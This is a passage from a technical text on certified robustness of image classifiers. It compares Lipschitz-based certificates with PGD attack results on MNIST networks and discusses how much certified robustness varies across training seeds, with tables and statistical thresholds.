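The penalised network has the lower limit and the lower failure rate at all eight radii tested. This is limited support, because all eight comparisons involve the same pair of networks. The size of the difference in limits also doesn't match the size of the difference in failure rates. At radius 1/256, the ordinary network's limit is 2.4 times the penalised network's, but the failure rates differ by only 0.08 points. At radius 1/2, the limits differ by a third and the failure rates by more than a factor of two.

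At a radius of 1/2, the limit is also practically the same for all 20 points in each network, so it describes the network as a whole rather than any particular image.

Xu and Sivaranjani turn the Lipschitz limit into a certificate by dividing the margin by √2 times the limit, because the gap between two logits can change √2 times as fast as the full list of logits. A limit proven for one region doesn't apply outside it, so a smaller region can lower the limit but also caps the certified distance. For one point with a margin of about 1.47, the limit for radius 1/32 is 49.4, which gives a certified distance of 0.021. The limit for radius 1/64 is only 33.6, which would give 0.031, but the proof stops at 1/64, or about 0.016. The best result for this point is therefore 0.021, the largest of the 20.

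The next table compares the certificates for the penalised network with the attack on the same network.

| Radius | Points certified, out of 20 | PGD failures on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 19 | 1.87% |
| 1/128 | 18 | 1.88% |
| 1/64 | 7 | 1.90% |
| 1/32 | 0 | 1.94% |
| 1/2 | 0 | 4.25% |

Between radius 1/256 and 1/32, the certified share falls from 95% to zero while the attack result hardly changes. Most of the 1.9% is probably ordinary error, since both networks misclassify up to 2% of clean images. Even at 1/2, about 24 times the largest certified distance, PGD leaves the label of nearly every image unchanged. The table is consistent with the rule that a certified distance can't exceed the distance at which an attack succeeds, but the certificates give almost no information about how robust this network is beyond a very small radius. Their average certified distance is still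 6.1 times as large as the one from multiplying the layers' stretching factors.

Certified and attacked accuracy can be close. In the small CIFAR-10 network from the first section, they are within half a point of each other, though achieving this greatly reduced clean accuracy.

### How much two training runs can differ

Comparisons like the one between the two MNIST networks use one training run per method. A run with a different random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training images, would give different results. Le and Cao (2026) measured this variation in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*.

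They trained ten small ResNets on MNIST with ten seeds, stopping each at 99.4% test accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN, a leading verification program, on the same 100 test images for each network, with five minutes per image. They repeated the experiment on detecting frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. The perturbation limits apply to each pixel, and the table shows the limit with the largest variation for each dataset.

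| Dataset | ε | Standard deviation of clean accuracy | Average share certified | Standard deviation of share certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.007 | 0.057 points | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 0.198 points | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

Networks with nearly the same clean accuracy can differ widely in how many images the program can certify. On MNIST, these differences come from the networks rather than the choice of images. When Le and Cao split the 100 images in half, the networks' results on the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.97. On the Mars images, the correlation was between 0.31 and 0.83, depending on ε, so a network that did well on one half often did no better than average on the other.

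These figures give a rough idea of how large a difference between two methods must be before chance is an unlikely explanation. If each method's results vary from run to run with standard deviation σ, the difference between two single runs has standard deviation √2σ and must exceed about 2.8σ to meet the usual 95% standard. That is 80 percentage points for the MNIST networks and 33 for the Mars networks. Averaging ten runs of each method lowers the thresholds to about 25 and 10 points.

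Le and Cao compare their standard deviations with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness. The papers' largest improvements range from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers reports confidence intervals. Le and Cao conclude that such improvements are unconvincing. Their call for confidence intervals is reasonable, but the comparison is probably too harsh. They trained their networks with plain cross-entropy, whereas methods designed for certification push every run towards a high certified share and may vary much less. The MNIST variation is also largest where the average is near one half. Some of this variation may come from the five-minute limit, because an image that the program can't decide in time counts as uncertified even if it is robust.

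Le and Cao didn't attack the ten networks, so it is unclear whether the networks' accuracy under attack varies as widely. Adversarially trained networks can be far more consistent. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a standard deviation of 0.79 points for ten-step PGD training, which implies a threshold of about 2.2 points between two single runs. For NuAT, an unstable method whose standard deviation was 19 points in one study, the threshold is over 50 points.

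By this standard, the first-order estimate makes only small errors in ranking RobustBench networks. Among the pairs it puts in the wrong order, the largest gap is 2.6 points in the share of accuracy kept, or about 2.2 points of robust accuracy for a network with 85% clean accuracy. Retraining that pair with new seeds could also change their order under PGD.
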